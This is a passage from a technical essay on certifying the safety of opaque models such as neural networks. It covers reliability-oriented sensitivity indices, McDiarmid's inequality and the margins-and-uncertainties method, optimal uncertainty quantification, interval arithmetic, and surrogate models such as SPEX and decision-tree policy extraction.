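Estimating them also takes a lot of computation. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) describes the standard estimators as often too slow to be practical for the failure indicator. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* says that even estimating the failure probability itself with a 10% error takes about 10^(r+2) random runs when that probability is near 10^(−r). For a probability of one in a million, that is 100 million runs.

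An approach that needs less computation starts with a set of failures and compares each input's distribution among them with its overall distribution. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of failure for each value of the input. In the 36-input model, each of the 20 jump inputs equals 1 in half of all runs and in every failure. Ten failures would usually be enough to identify all 20, because there is only about a 3% chance that at least one ordinary input also takes the same value in all ten. But finding ten failures by random sampling would take about 10 million runs.

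Some methods find failures faster by keeping the runs with the highest outputs and drawing new inputs near them. They work well if the output rises gradually towards failure. In the 36-input model, they would reveal how the 16 ordinary inputs raise the output but nothing about the other 20, because the output shows no sign of the jump until all 20 are in place.

Comparing inputs one at a time can also miss a cause. In the three-input example, every failure happens at night, but pedestrians wear light clothes in half of the failures, just as they do in general, so clothing would appear irrelevant. Total target indices would reveal its role, but to calculate them from failures, an analyst must estimate the joint distribution of all the inputs except one. Ehre and colleagues note that this limits the approach to problems with few inputs.

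*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* extends the approach to more inputs, including correlated ones, by calculating Shapley effects for the failure indicator. Earlier methods typically handled fewer than 10 inputs. With 5,000 failures, the new method gave mostly good estimates for a simple linear model with 30 inputs and a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. It did worse on a 10-input model of how forest fires spread. With 5,400 failures, three versions of the method agreed but missed the reference values. The method's error bounds do not cover bias in the estimated distributions, so agreement between versions is weak evidence that they are right.

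### Quantiles and changed distributions

Another repair is to study extreme outputs without fixing a failure threshold. A quantile is the output level that a model exceeds with a chosen probability, so a model exceeds its 99.9% quantile about once in 1,000 runs. *New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast* (2013) provides a general recipe for such indices, with Sobol indices as a special case. The mean is the single guess at the output with the smallest average squared error, and that error is the variance. The 99.9% quantile is also a best guess, but under a penalty that is 999 times as large for guessing too low as for guessing too high by the same amount. A *quantile-oriented index* is the share of this penalty that knowing the input removes on average, just as a first-order Sobol index is a share of the variance.

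To calculate a quantile-oriented index, an analyst needs the output's quantile for each value of the input. An exact formula rarely exists, so *Estimation of quantile oriented sensitivity indices* (2017) estimates these quantiles from runs with similar input values. This is difficult because few runs have both an extreme output and an input close to a given value. In *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018), Raguet and Marrel also object that these indices suit only a single, continuous output and are harder to interpret than the chance of a failure.

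The quantile also has to be as extreme as the failures of interest. In the 36-input model, the 99.99% quantile is 3.5 with or without the jump.

*Perturbed-law indices* measure how much the failure probability changes if the assumed distribution of an input is wrong. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2012) changes one input's distribution, for example by shifting its mean, while keeping it as close as possible to the original. If the failure probability rises from p to p′, the index is p′/p − 1. If it falls, the index is 1 − p/p′. An index of 1 means that the failure probability doubles, and −1 means that it halves.

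When the night-time share of the imaginary brake's encounters rose from 10% to 40% in winter, the brake's failure probability rose about 3.7-fold, so the index is about 2.7. The analyst can estimate the index without new runs by reweighting the existing ones, so that each night-time failure counts four times as much and each daytime failure counts two-thirds as much.

Reweighting works only if the original runs include failures, and it cannot cover conditions that never occurred in those runs. For example, if nobody drove in snow, reweighting the data cannot show the effect of snow. Changing one input at a time can also understate the danger. In the 36-input model, raising the chance that one jump input equals 1 from 50% to 60% increases the failure rate by only 20%, but doing so for all 20 jump inputs increases it about 38-fold.

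The method also works for quantiles. *An information geometry approach for robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification* (2020) searches all changes of a given size to an input's distribution for the ones that move the quantile furthest.

### Bounding the indices with derivatives

A different repair makes total indices cheaper to bound. The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how steeply the output changes as input i changes, and the average of its square is νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²]. Roustant and colleagues use this average to bound the total index:

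Tᵢ ≤ Cᵢ νᵢ / Var f(X).

The constant Cᵢ depends only on the distribution of input i. It comes from a Poincaré inequality, which states that the variance of a function of one variable is at most Cᵢ times its average squared slope. The proof fixes all the other inputs, applies the inequality to input i, and then averages over the others. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) gives this proof in a more general form. For example, if f is the sum of two independent standard normal inputs, then Cᵢ = 1, νᵢ = 1 and the variance of f is 2, so the bound is 1/2, which equals the total index.

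With white-box access to a neural network, an engineer can calculate the derivatives for all d inputs together using a few times the compute of one run. Jansen's method needs another run for each input, so it takes far more compute for images, which have many inputs.

The bound requires an output without jumps, so it can apply to a detection score but not to the failure indicator. It also fails if an input's values lie in separate intervals. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A function that equals 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second has zero slope wherever the input can fall, yet it varies. The bound fails for binary inputs for the same reason, so the method cannot handle the 36-input model.

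For some heavy-tailed inputs, whose extreme values are relatively common, no finite constant exists. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (Heredia, 2026) handles several such cases by weighting the slope more heavily in some places than in others. It also extends the bounds to groups of dependent inputs and gets more accurate results on a flood model than the unweighted method.

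Even a perfect derivative-based bound only limits a share of variance, so the analyst still needs Cantelli's inequality to turn that limit into a bound on the chance of failure. And if the analyst estimates νᵢ from a sample, a steep but rarely visited region can go undetected, just as the jump did.

### Where to measure and test

Sensitivity analysis is easier to defend as a guide to where engineers should focus than as a bound on the chance of failure. Raguet and Marrel describe ranking the inputs as a way to understand a system and to direct investment in controlling it. If the ranking is imperfect, engineers waste some effort, but an error in a claimed bound can make the safety claim false.

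In *Sensitivity analysis using perturbed-law based indices for quantiles*, Sueur, Iooss and Delage (2017) studied a power-plant component that could be damaged if it got too hot. Experts could give only a range for each of nine physical constants in the simulation. Using 1,000 runs, the researchers shifted the assumed mean of each constant and recalculated the 95% quantile of the peak temperature. Shifting the mean of the most influential constant raised the quantile by at most 4%. This helps engineers decide which constant to measure more precisely and gives some reassurance that the result does not depend heavily on the experts' ranges.

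Lemaître and colleagues use the sign of the index in a similar way. If plausible changes to an input's distribution raise the failure probability, engineers should study that input more closely. If the changes lower it, the original estimate was cautious and further study is less urgent. For the brake, an index of 2.7 would justify finding out how many encounters happen after dark.

It would also be a reason to test more at night. In summer, night-time encounters make up 10% of the total but account for 92% of the failures, so if the tests matched summer traffic, most would take place in daytime, when the brake rarely fails. Engineers can run extra night-time tests and correct for the true proportions afterwards.

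This advice depends on the assumed distributions, and *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) gives a way to check how much the indices change when those distributions are slightly wrong. Using a ranking to add tests is also safer than using it to remove variation. Engineers who concentrate on the high-ranking inputs can still draw the others at random, usually with little extra effort. In the 36-input model, random draws would give each test a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the jump, while fixing the 20 low-ranking inputs at 0 would prevent any test from exposing it.

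## What can be certified from the largest effect of each input?

Sobol indices give little weight to large effects that rarely occur. The *oscillation* of an input is its largest effect:

Dᵢ = max |f(x) − f(x′)|,

where x and x′ are any two points in the operating domain that differ only in input i. In the three-input example, where the brake's score was 2X₁ + X₂X₃, nightfall changes the score by 4, and a change of clothing or background changes it by 2. The oscillations are therefore 4, 2 and 2, and they would be the same if 99% of encounters happened by day.

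In the 36-input model, the oscillation is 0.5 for each of the 16 ordinary inputs and 100 for each of the 20 jump inputs. An engineer who ranked the inputs by oscillation would not fix the jump inputs at 0. Oscillations also give a bound on the chance of failure, a use that engineers developed from a method for assessing nuclear weapons.

### Margins and uncertainties

The United States stopped test explosions of nuclear weapons in 1992, so its weapons laboratories have since had to judge by other means whether ageing warheads would still work. According to a review by the National Academies, the laboratories began using a framework called *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU) in 2001. Engineers list the stages that have to go right in an explosion. For each stage, they compare the uncertainty U with the margin M, the distance between the expected performance and the point of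 failure.

In the review's example, a detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the combined uncertainty is 15 volts, so M/U is 3.3. The National Academies recommended that the laboratories expand their use of QMU, but found that the laboratories' list of stages and margins was incomplete and that the method relied on expert judgement.

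A ratio of 3.3 does not give a probability of failure. In *Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities*, Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz (2008) complained that users of QMU often did not define M and U precisely and had no clear way to turn the ratio into a probability. To solve both problems, they used an inequality that the mathematician Colin McDiarmid published in 1989.

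### McDiarmid's inequality

Suppose the inputs vary independently and the output has mean μ. For any a > 0,

P[f(X) ≤ μ − a] ≤ exp(−2a²/D²), where D² = D₁² + D₂² + … + D_d².

The same bound applies to outputs at least a above the mean. We can call D the combined oscillation.

The inequality can be proved by revealing the inputs one at a time and updating the expected output after each. The expectation starts at μ and ends at f(X). Revealing input i moves it by an amount that averages zero and lies in an interval no wider than Dᵢ. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of exp(λ × move) is then at most exp(λ²Dᵢ²/8) for any number λ. Multiplying these bounds together shows that the average of exp(λ × total deviation) is at most exp(λ²D²/8), so the probability that the deviation reaches a is at most exp(λ²D²/8 − λa). Choosing λ = 4a/D² minimises this bound and gives the inequality.

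The certification test follows directly. Let the system fail when its output is at or below some threshold, and let M be the mean output minus that threshold. The failure probability is at most exp(−2M²/D²), which is no greater than ε if

M/D ≥ √(½ ln(1/ε)).

The ratio must be at least 1.86 for a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, 2.63 for 1 in a million and 3.22 for 1 in a billion. If engineers have to estimate the mean from a sample of runs, they subtract an allowance for error from the margin, and the result then holds with a stated confidence.

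The test requires the mean score but no other information about how often each input value occurs. The imaginary brake had a mean score of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.45. With that margin, a tolerance of one in a billion allows a combined oscillation, D, of up to 0.14, whereas Cantelli's inequality allowed a standard deviation of only 0.000014. But 0.14 is still a severe limit, because it applies to the largest effects anywhere in the operating domain. If changing one input could ever take the score from 1 to 0, D would be at least 1, and the bound on the failure probability would be at least about 67%.

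The 36-input model has a combined oscillation of about 447 and fails when its output is 50 above the mean. McDiarmid's inequality puts an upper bound of 97.5% on its failure probability, although the true probability is about one in a million. The oscillations reflect the jump but not how rarely all 20 inputs equal 1.

The inequality requires the inputs to be independent. Suppose the output is the average of 40 inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each oscillation is 0.05, and the inequality limits the probability of an output of −1 to about 2 in a billion. If the inputs always matched one another, the oscillations would not change, but the output would be −1 half the time. Neighbouring pixels in a street image usually have similar colours, so engineers cannot simply apply the inequality with pixels as the inputs. Lucas and colleagues mention versions for dependent inputs but do not pursue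 them.

### The best bound from the same information

McDiarmid's inequality is valid under its assumptions, but its bound is often looser than necessary. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) looks for the best possible bound, which is the highest failure probability among all combinations of a function and an input distribution that fit what the engineers know. Any smaller bound would be wrong for at least one of these combinations.

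The main example is a gun at the California Institute of Technology that fires steel balls 1.8 mm wide at steel plates. The inputs are the plate's thickness (1.5 to 2.7 mm), the angle of impact (0 to 30 degrees from head-on) and the ball's speed (2.1 to 2.8 km/s). The output is the area of the hole. Failure is defined from the gunner's point of view, as a shot that makes no hole. For this exercise, a formula fitted to 56 experiments is assumed to give the true area.

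The oscillations are 8.86 mm² for thickness, 4.17 mm² for angle and 7.20 mm² for speed, and the mean area is at least 5.5 mm². The squares of the oscillations add up to 147.7, so McDiarmid's inequality gives exp(−2 × 5.5²/147.7), or 66.4%. More information, or better use of it, lowers the bound:

| What the engineers use | Highest possible chance of no hole |
|---|---|
| Oscillations and mean, with McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
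| Oscillations and mean, with the best possible bound | 43.7% |
| The full formula and the mean | 37.9% |
| The full formula, the mean and the median speed | 30.0% |
| The full formula, with every input spread evenly over its range | 3.8% |

The last figure is the exact failure probability, because nothing remains unknown. In this example, knowing exactly how the output depends on the inputs lowered the best bound by only about 6 percentage points. Also knowing exactly how often each input value occurs lowered it by another 34. This suggests that, for an opaque model, data about the operating domain may sometimes lower a bound more than a better account of the model would.

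The 43.7% comes from a scenario in which thickness and speed each have a good value and a bad value. If both are bad, there is no hole. A good thickness adds 8.86 mm² to the hole's area, and a good speed adds 7.20 mm². For a mean area of 5.5 mm², failures are most frequent when thickness is bad 59.6% of the time and speed is bad 73.3% of the time. Both are then bad 59.6% × 73.3% = 43.7% of the time.

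The angle never changes in this scenario. A good angle on some shots would prevent more failures than the extra hole area, at most 4.17 mm² per shot, would allow on other shots. An engineer could therefore pay to remove the angle's effect entirely, and the best bound would still be 43.7%. McDiarmid's bound would fall from 66.4% to 62.9%, even though the best available guarantee had not improved.

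The 43.7% comes from a proved formula, whereas the 37.9% comes from a numerical search. Owhadi and colleagues proved that the search needs to consider only distributions in which each input takes at most two values. They then used an optimisation program called mystic, described in *Building a Framework for Predictive Science* (McKerns, Strand and colleagues, 2012). The program evaluated the formula 15,300 times. If such a search stops before it reaches the true maximum, the reported bound is too low, so they use a special symbol to separate numerical results from theorems.

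### Certify, de-certify or cannot decide

The same information also determines the lowest possible failure probability. Comparing both limits with the tolerance ε gives three possible verdicts:

- **Certify** if the highest possible failure probability is at most ε, because the system is then safe in every scenario that fits the information.
- **De-certify** if the lowest possible failure probability is above ε, because the system is then unsafe in every such scenario.
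- **Cannot decide** if some scenarios are safe and others are unsafe.

If the gunner would tolerate a failure rate of 50%, the best bound certifies the gun, but McDiarmid's inequality, applied to the same information, is not enough to decide. With a tolerance of 1%, neither bound is enough to decide, because the oscillations and the mean are also consistent with a gun that always makes a hole of 6 mm². If the engineers then established that every input was spread evenly over its range, the failure probability would be exactly 3.8% and they would de-certify the gun.

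When they cannot decide, engineers can calculate which measurement to make next without firing any new shots. For each candidate measurement, Owhadi and colleagues calculate the gap that would remain between the highest and lowest failure probabilities after the least helpful result, then choose the measurement with the smallest gap. For the steel plates, the best measurement to make first was the variance of the thickness, followed by its mean.

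All three verdicts hold only if the information is correct. If the inputs depend on one another, or somebody has underestimated an oscillation, a certified system may be unsafe.

### When the plain range does better

Timothy Wallstrom, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, pointed out that engineers often have a simpler option than McDiarmid's inequality. *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems* (Wallstrom, 2013) compares the inequality with the range R of the output, its highest value minus its lowest. If the mean lies in the middle of that range, no output can be more than R/2 away from it. A system with a margin larger than R/2 then cannot fail, so McDiarmid's inequality is worth using only if it allows a smaller margin.

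His condition uses the *effective number of inputs*:

n_eff = (D₁ + … + D_d)² / (D₁² + … + D_d²).

This equals d if all the oscillations are equal and approaches 1 if one input dominates. The margin that McDiarmid's inequality requires is D√(½ ln(1/ε)), which is the same as

(D₁ + … + D_d) × √(ln(1/ε) / (2n_eff)).

The sum of the oscillations is at least R, because we can get from the lowest output to the highest by changing one input at a time. The required margin is therefore at least R√(ln(1/ε)/(2n_eff)), which can be smaller than R/2 only if

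n_eff > 2 ln(1/ε).

The effective number of inputs must exceed 10.6 for ε = 0.005 and about 41 for ε = 10⁻⁹. The steel-impact model has 2.8, and Wallstrom often found only three or four effective inputs in the computer models he examined. The required number can fall to as little as a quarter of these values if only deviations in one direction matter and the mean is near the opposite end of the range.

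In the detonator example, the firing system supplies at least 140 volts within the stated limits and the detonator needs at most 105, so it always fires. Applied to the same limits, which give oscillations of 20 and 10 volts, McDiarmid's inequality shows only that the failure probability is at most 1 in 22,000. Wallstrom notes that QMU in its original form was essentially a range bound, so in this case the attempt to make it rigorous weakened the guarantee.

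Many systems cannot have a margin as large as half the range. If the margin is a fraction r of the range, McDiarmid's inequality can certify the system only if n_eff > ln(1/ε)/(2r²). With a margin of a tenth of the range, ε = 0.005 requires 265 effective inputs and ε = 10⁻⁹ requires more than 1,000. The brake's margin is 0.45 of the range, so ε = 10⁻⁹ requires at least 52 effective inputs.

A model can have enough effective inputs to meet Wallstrom's condition and still not get a useful bound. The 36-input model has about 20 effective inputs. Its margin is 46% of its range, so the condition requires only 12.4 for ε = 0.005, but McDiarmid's inequality gave a bound of 97.5%. The model's oscillations add up to 2,008, while its range is only 108, because all 20 jump inputs can cause the same jump. Interactions like this make the inequality much weaker than the condition alone would suggest.

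*Uncertainty quantification via codimension-one partitioning* (Sullivan, Topcu and colleagues, 2010) showed that dividing the operating domain into suitable pieces can make the bound as tight as we like. In the 36-input model, the jump is impossible whenever the first jump input equals 0, which is half the time. Treating that half separately cuts the overall bound to about 49%, and doing the same with a second jump input cuts it to about 24%. Doing this for all 20 jump inputs gives 21 pieces and a bound equal to the true failure probability. This works because we know where the jump is and how likely each piece is, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a trained network.

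Lucas and colleagues studied a more favourable case. They simulated a ring that crumples as it implodes, divided into segments whose stiffness varied independently. The combined oscillation fell as they increased the number of segments, to roughly 40% of its initial value with ten times as many. They concluded that the method is particularly attractive for large systems with many random inputs. But each segment of the ring mattered less as the segments got smaller. A camera with more pixels would bring the same benefit only if each pixel's largest effect shrank in a similar way and the pixels varied independently.

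### Finding the oscillations of a trained network

Everything so far assumes that the oscillations are known. An oscillation is the largest change over the whole operating domain, so an estimate from sampled inputs is too low unless the sample happens to hit the maximum. Underestimating an oscillation is dangerous because it makes the failure bound too low as well.

Suppose an engineer estimates the oscillations of the 36-input model by flipping each input at 10,000 random points. There is a 68% chance that none of these flips produces the jump. In that case, the engineer would record an oscillation of 0 for each of the 20 jump inputs and a combined oscillation of 2. McDiarmid's inequality would then give a failure probability below 10⁻⁵⁴², far below the true probability.

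Lucas and colleagues used two optimisation methods to look for the largest changes in their ring. One was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best inputs found so far, and the other followed the slope of the output. The two gave almost the same results. This is reassuring for a ring, but it doesn't prove that the searches found the largest changes, and both methods could miss the jump in the 36-input model.

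Engineers can put an upper limit on an input's oscillation if they know how steep the function can be. In *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification for Legacy Data Observations of Lipschitz Functions*, Sullivan, McKerns and colleagues (2012) assume a *Lipschitz constant* for each input, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in that input. The oscillation is then at most the constant times the width of the input's range, and existing test results can lower this limit. In their main example, only 2 of the 32 test results affected the final bound on the failure probability. They stress that without such an assumption, a finite number of results implies nothing about the output anywhere else. An auditor with only black-box access to an opaque network cannot verify the constant.

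Two other approaches break the problem into parts. One adds the oscillations of a simpler model to those of the residual, the difference between that model and the real system, but this requires a bound on the residual. The other follows the effects through a chain of components. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical multiscale quantification of material uncertainty*, did this for a magnesium plate struck by a steel ball. They calculated how far uncertainty about the metal's crystals could change the parameters of a model of the material, and then how far those parameters could change the dent in the plate. Combining the results gives an upper limit for the whole system without testing it as a whole. However, they used genetic algorithms to find the largest change at each step, so the limit is guaranteed only if those searches succeeded.

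A network is also a chain of components, so with white-box access we can calculate instead of searching. *Interval arithmetic* replaces each number with a range and calculates the range of every intermediate result, much as we found earlier that a single unit's output could not exceed 0.9. The calculated range always contains the true one, so the only possible error is that it is too wide.

Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, use interval arithmetic to rank inputs. They divide the range of one input into equal pieces and leave all the others at their full ranges. For each piece, they calculate the range of the output. The index is

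Sᵢ = 1 − (average width of the output range over the pieces) / (width of the full output range).

The index is 0 if narrowing the input does not narrow the output, and it approaches 1 if the input alone determines the output. Computing the index requires no probability distribution, and a rare combination counts as much as a common one. In a continuous version of the 36-input model, the 20 jump inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, the model adds 100 times their product, and each ordinary input also varies continuously. With 50 pieces, the index is about 0.45 for each jump input and about 0.005 for each ordinary input.

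Ochnio and de Angelis tested the interval method on a network with five units and 16 parameters, which they had trained to imitate a cubic curve. They let each parameter vary by up to 1 in either direction and compared the results with total Sobol indices at 31 points along the curve. The two methods broadly agreed on which parameters mattered most, although they ranked some differently. The interval method took about 800 runs and 300 seconds, while the Sobol indices took at least 8,192 runs and 600 seconds. Ochnio and de Angelis also added a sixth unit that could not affect the output in the range they studied, and both methods gave its three parameters an index of exactly 0.

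They also tried a black-box version that estimates each output range by sampling. It gave clearly positive indices to parameters that had no effect, and they advise against using it for models with more than five inputs.

The experiment falls far short of certifying a network. It measured the effects of changing the weights, whereas a safety argument usually concerns changes in the inputs. The index also ranks parameters but is not an oscillation, so engineers cannot use it in McDiarmid's inequality.

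Larger networks also make interval arithmetic less precise. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two appearances of x as if they could differ. This problem doesn't arise in the small network, where each parameter appears only once in the formula for the output. With a second hidden layer, each weight in the first layer reaches the output through several units and so appears several times, although Ochnio and de Angelis expect each parameter to appear only once in deeper networks too. A pixel's value is repeated even in a network with one hidden layer, because it feeds into many units. The calculated ranges would still contain every possible output, but they could be too wide to certify anything.

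## When can a simpler surrogate model stand in for the real one?

Most of the calculations described so far would be easy if f were a short formula instead of a large network. A *surrogate* is a simpler model g that engineers fit to imitate f, and the *residual* is the difference f(x) − g(x). Engineers can analyse g thoroughly, but their results apply to f only to the extent that they can bound the residual.

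### Fitting a surrogate to queries

To build a surrogate g, an analyst runs the real model on a set of inputs and fits g to the outputs. The methods differ mainly in the form of g.

A *polynomial chaos expansion* is a weighted sum of polynomials in the inputs:

g(X) = c₀ + Σ cⱼψⱼ(X).

The analyst chooses polynomials ψⱼ to suit the input distribution, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. The variance of g is the sum of the squares cⱼ², and the analyst can calculate the Sobol indices of g without further runs. An input's total index is the sum of the squared coefficients of every polynomial that contains the input, divided by the variance. The brake's score in the three-input example, 2X₁ + X₂X₃, is already an expansion of this kind. Its coefficients are 2 and 1, so the variance is 4 + 1 = 5 and clothing has a total index of 1/5, as before. But the number of coefficients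 grows quickly with the number of inputs. With polynomials up to the third degree, 10 inputs need 286 coefficients and 1,000 inputs need about 168 million.

A *Gaussian process* predicts the output at a new input from the outputs at nearby inputs, and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The analyst has to assume how quickly the correlation between two outputs falls as their inputs move apart. Once that assumption is fixed, the standard deviation depends on the runs' inputs and not on their outputs. If an analyst fitted a Gaussian process to runs of the 36-input model that all missed the jump, the standard deviations would typically be about 1 or less, and the jump would lie about 100 standard deviations from the prediction.

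A *local linear model* approximates the real model only near one input. LIME, a popular method, makes randomly altered copies of that input, runs the real model on them and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.

A *decision tree* reaches an output through a series of simple questions about the input. Larger trees can imitate a model more closely but are harder to read. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, search for trees that balance accuracy and readability well, then use a solver to prove that no slightly different balance would improve both. The proof covers only this trade-off, so even the best tree of a given size may often disagree with the model. The accuracy is also an average over a distribution of inputs.

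### What the surrogate is for

The simplest use of a surrogate is to save computation. Engineers might use g to find the street scenes with the lowest predicted detection scores, then run the real brake network on those scenes. No safety claim depends on g, because if the network misses a pedestrian, the failure is real even if g is a poor approximation. If the network misses nobody, the engineers have wasted some runs.

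Using g as evidence about f is much more demanding. Suppose the model fails when its output is at or below a threshold c. For any allowance δ,

P[f(X) ≤ c] ≤ P[g(X) ≤ c + δ] + P[g(X) − f(X) > δ].

The first probability on the right is easy to estimate because running g takes little compute. The second is the chance that g overestimates the output by more than δ, and estimating it requires runs of f. Showing by random sampling that this happens less than once in a billion inputs would take about as many runs of f as testing f directly. The surrogate therefore helps only if engineers have another way to limit the residual.

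A third option is to deploy g instead of f. The safety argument then concerns only g, and the residual affects only how well the system does its job.

### Bounding the residual

Changing one input changes f by at most the change in g plus the change in the residual. The combined oscillations therefore satisfy

D_f ≤ D_g + D_(f−g).

McKerns and colleagues use the right-hand side as a cautious measure of the real system's uncertainty. Under McDiarmid's inequality, the imaginary brake could have a combined oscillation of up to 0.14 for a tolerance of one in a billion. A surrogate with a combined oscillation of 0.08 would therefore leave 0.06 for the residual.

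A limit on the size of the residual can be more useful than a limit on its oscillation. If g is always within δ of f, engineers can apply McDiarmid's inequality to g and reduce the margin by 2δ. They subtract δ once because the mean of g may be lower than the mean of f by up to δ, and again because f may fail while g is up to δ above the threshold. For the same brake and surrogate, δ could be as large as 0.096.

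Both conditions require a limit that holds over the whole operating domain, and a good average fit does not provide one. In the 36-input model, suppose the surrogate g is the sum of the 16 ordinary inputs. It explains 99% of the variance and is exactly right except on about one input in a million, where it is wrong by 100. The combined oscillation of g is 2, so considering g alone would make failure look practically impossible. The residual's combined oscillation is 447, and including it removes almost the entire guarantee.

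The surrogate could explain 99% of the variance and still be wrong by any amount on the rare input. Suppose the ordinary inputs contribute 1 to the variance, and the rare input causes a jump of size J with probability 0.01/J². The jump then adds only about 0.01 to the variance, so a surrogate that misses it still explains 99%. This holds for a jump of 100 that happens once in a million runs and for a jump of 10,000 that happens once in 10 billion.

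With white-box access, engineers can use interval arithmetic to bound f − g, the difference between the real model f and its surrogate g. But the calculation must include all of f, so it is usually no easier than bounding f itself.

### Sparse surrogates for language models

Surrogates for language models usually cover one text at a time. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) treats each word or sentence as a switch that either keeps it or replaces it with a placeholder. The surrogate predicts a single number, such as the model's score for a positive film review or the likelihood of its original answer. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the polynomials in a polynomial chaos expansion are products of switches, and a text with n words has 2ⁿ such products.

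SPEX relies on only a few of these products having large coefficients. To find them without trying every combination, Kang and colleagues choose the masking patterns using an error-correcting code from telecommunications. They can then work out which combination of words caused the changes in the output, much as a receiver recovers a message from a noisy signal.

They measured fidelity with R², the share of the variance in the model's output that the surrogate explains:

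| | Film reviews | DROP (questions about a paragraph) | HotpotQA (questions across several articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | DistilBERT | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Inputs per text | 8 to about 2,000 words | 32 to about 1,000 words | 8 to 127 sentences |
| Queries per text | 16,128–43,008 | 21,504–43,008 | 16,128–31,488 |
| R² of SPEX | 0.71–1.00 | 0.48–0.67 | 0.57–0.87 |
| R² of LIME | 0.59–0.83 | 0.29–0.46 | 0.38–0.53 |

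The surrogate's fidelity on film reviews fell steadily as the reviews got longer. For the longest reviews, it still explained 71% of the variance with only about 82 terms on average.

However, each R² is an average over 10,000 random maskings of one text, which remove about half of its words, and the table averages these values over texts of similar length. A high R² therefore gives no information about how the model treats a different text, which would need its own surrogate and tens of thousands more queries. It also does not guarantee that the surrogate matches the model's output on the original text, because the unmasked text is only one of 2ⁿ maskings.

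A sparse surrogate could also miss a rare combination of words. In the 36-input model, writing the jump as products of switches spreads it over about a million terms, each with a coefficient of about 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary inputs. Any method that keeps only the largest terms would discard the whole jump.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used *ProxySPEX* to cut the number of queries by about a factor of ten for the same fidelity. They noticed that large interactions tend to contain smaller ones. If three words matter together, for example, pairs of those words usually matter too. They found that *gradient-boosted trees*, which add up many small decision trees, learn this pattern well from limited data. They fit these trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, then convert them into a sum of products. About 200 products are usually enough.

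The experiments used texts and captioned images with between 60 and 512 inputs. For each one with n inputs, they used 2 to 8 times n log₂ n queries, which is about 700 to 2,800 for 60 inputs and 9,200 to 37,000 for 512. They measured R² over 1,000 random maskings of each text or image. The savings depend on large interactions containing smaller ones, since the trees did worse on artificial functions without this pattern.

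These surrogates are most convincing when researchers check their findings against the real model. Kang and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. The surrogate indicated that an irrelevant final sentence, about not having stretched before pulling the lever, was hurting the model's performance. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

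Butler and colleagues did something similar with parts of a larger Llama model. They switched off random subsets of 96 attention heads, which pass information between words, and fitted a surrogate to the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. They used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep, then tested the reduced model on 111 other questions. It was more accurate than models reduced with a linear surrogate or by picking the best of 5,000 random subsets. A misleading surrogate would probably have shown up as lower accuracy on the second set of questions.

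### Putting the surrogate into service

Physics-based models of an aircraft are often too slow to run on board, so engineers train neural networks to imitate them. In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a thesis on certifying avionics that use machine learning, Vidot (2022) examined a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. The network has 15 inputs and two layers of 30 and 29 units. One natural requirement is *monotonicity*, which means that if the brakes get worse and nothing else changes, the estimated distance should not get shorter.

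Vidot checked this with an exact solver, a program that either finds an input with a stated property or proves that none exists. The check uses pairs of conditions that differ only in the state of the brakes. For each piece of the input space, the solver looks for a pair that violates the requirement and a pair that satisfies it. If it finds no violation, the requirement holds throughout the piece. If it finds only violations, the requirement fails throughout. If it finds both, the procedure divides the piece and checks each part.

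After the first pass, Vidot knew only that the requirement failed on between 0.03% and 11.57% of the space. After five passes, the range was 1.39% to 1.61%. The whole analysis took less than 10 hours on a laptop.

These percentages measure volume rather than probability, giving the same weight to common and very rare states of the brakes, so the requirement could fail on far more or far less than 1.6% of real landings. But the analysis shows where the failures are. Engineers could work out a probability if they know how often each condition occurs, or they could switch to a conventional backup function in the affected regions.

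An alternative is to build the requirement into the network. If all the weights are non-negative and no unit's output falls when its input rises, the whole network is monotonic. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) points out that such networks can be limited in what they can represent, and introduces a design that can approximate any monotonic function. Neither approach shows that the braking distances are accurate, because a network that underestimated every distance by 30% could still be monotonic.

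In Vidot's case, an opaque network replaces a physics model that experts understand. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) do the reverse and replace an opaque network with a decision tree. They start with a network that has learned to control a system, such as the paddle in the video game Pong. They let the current tree control the system, record the action the network would have chosen in each situation, train a new tree on these records, and repeat.

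The surrogate's training gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward, because a surrogate can match the network most of the time and still perform badly. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which a policy that almost always agrees with the network earns no reward, while one that disagrees far more often earns nearly the maximum.

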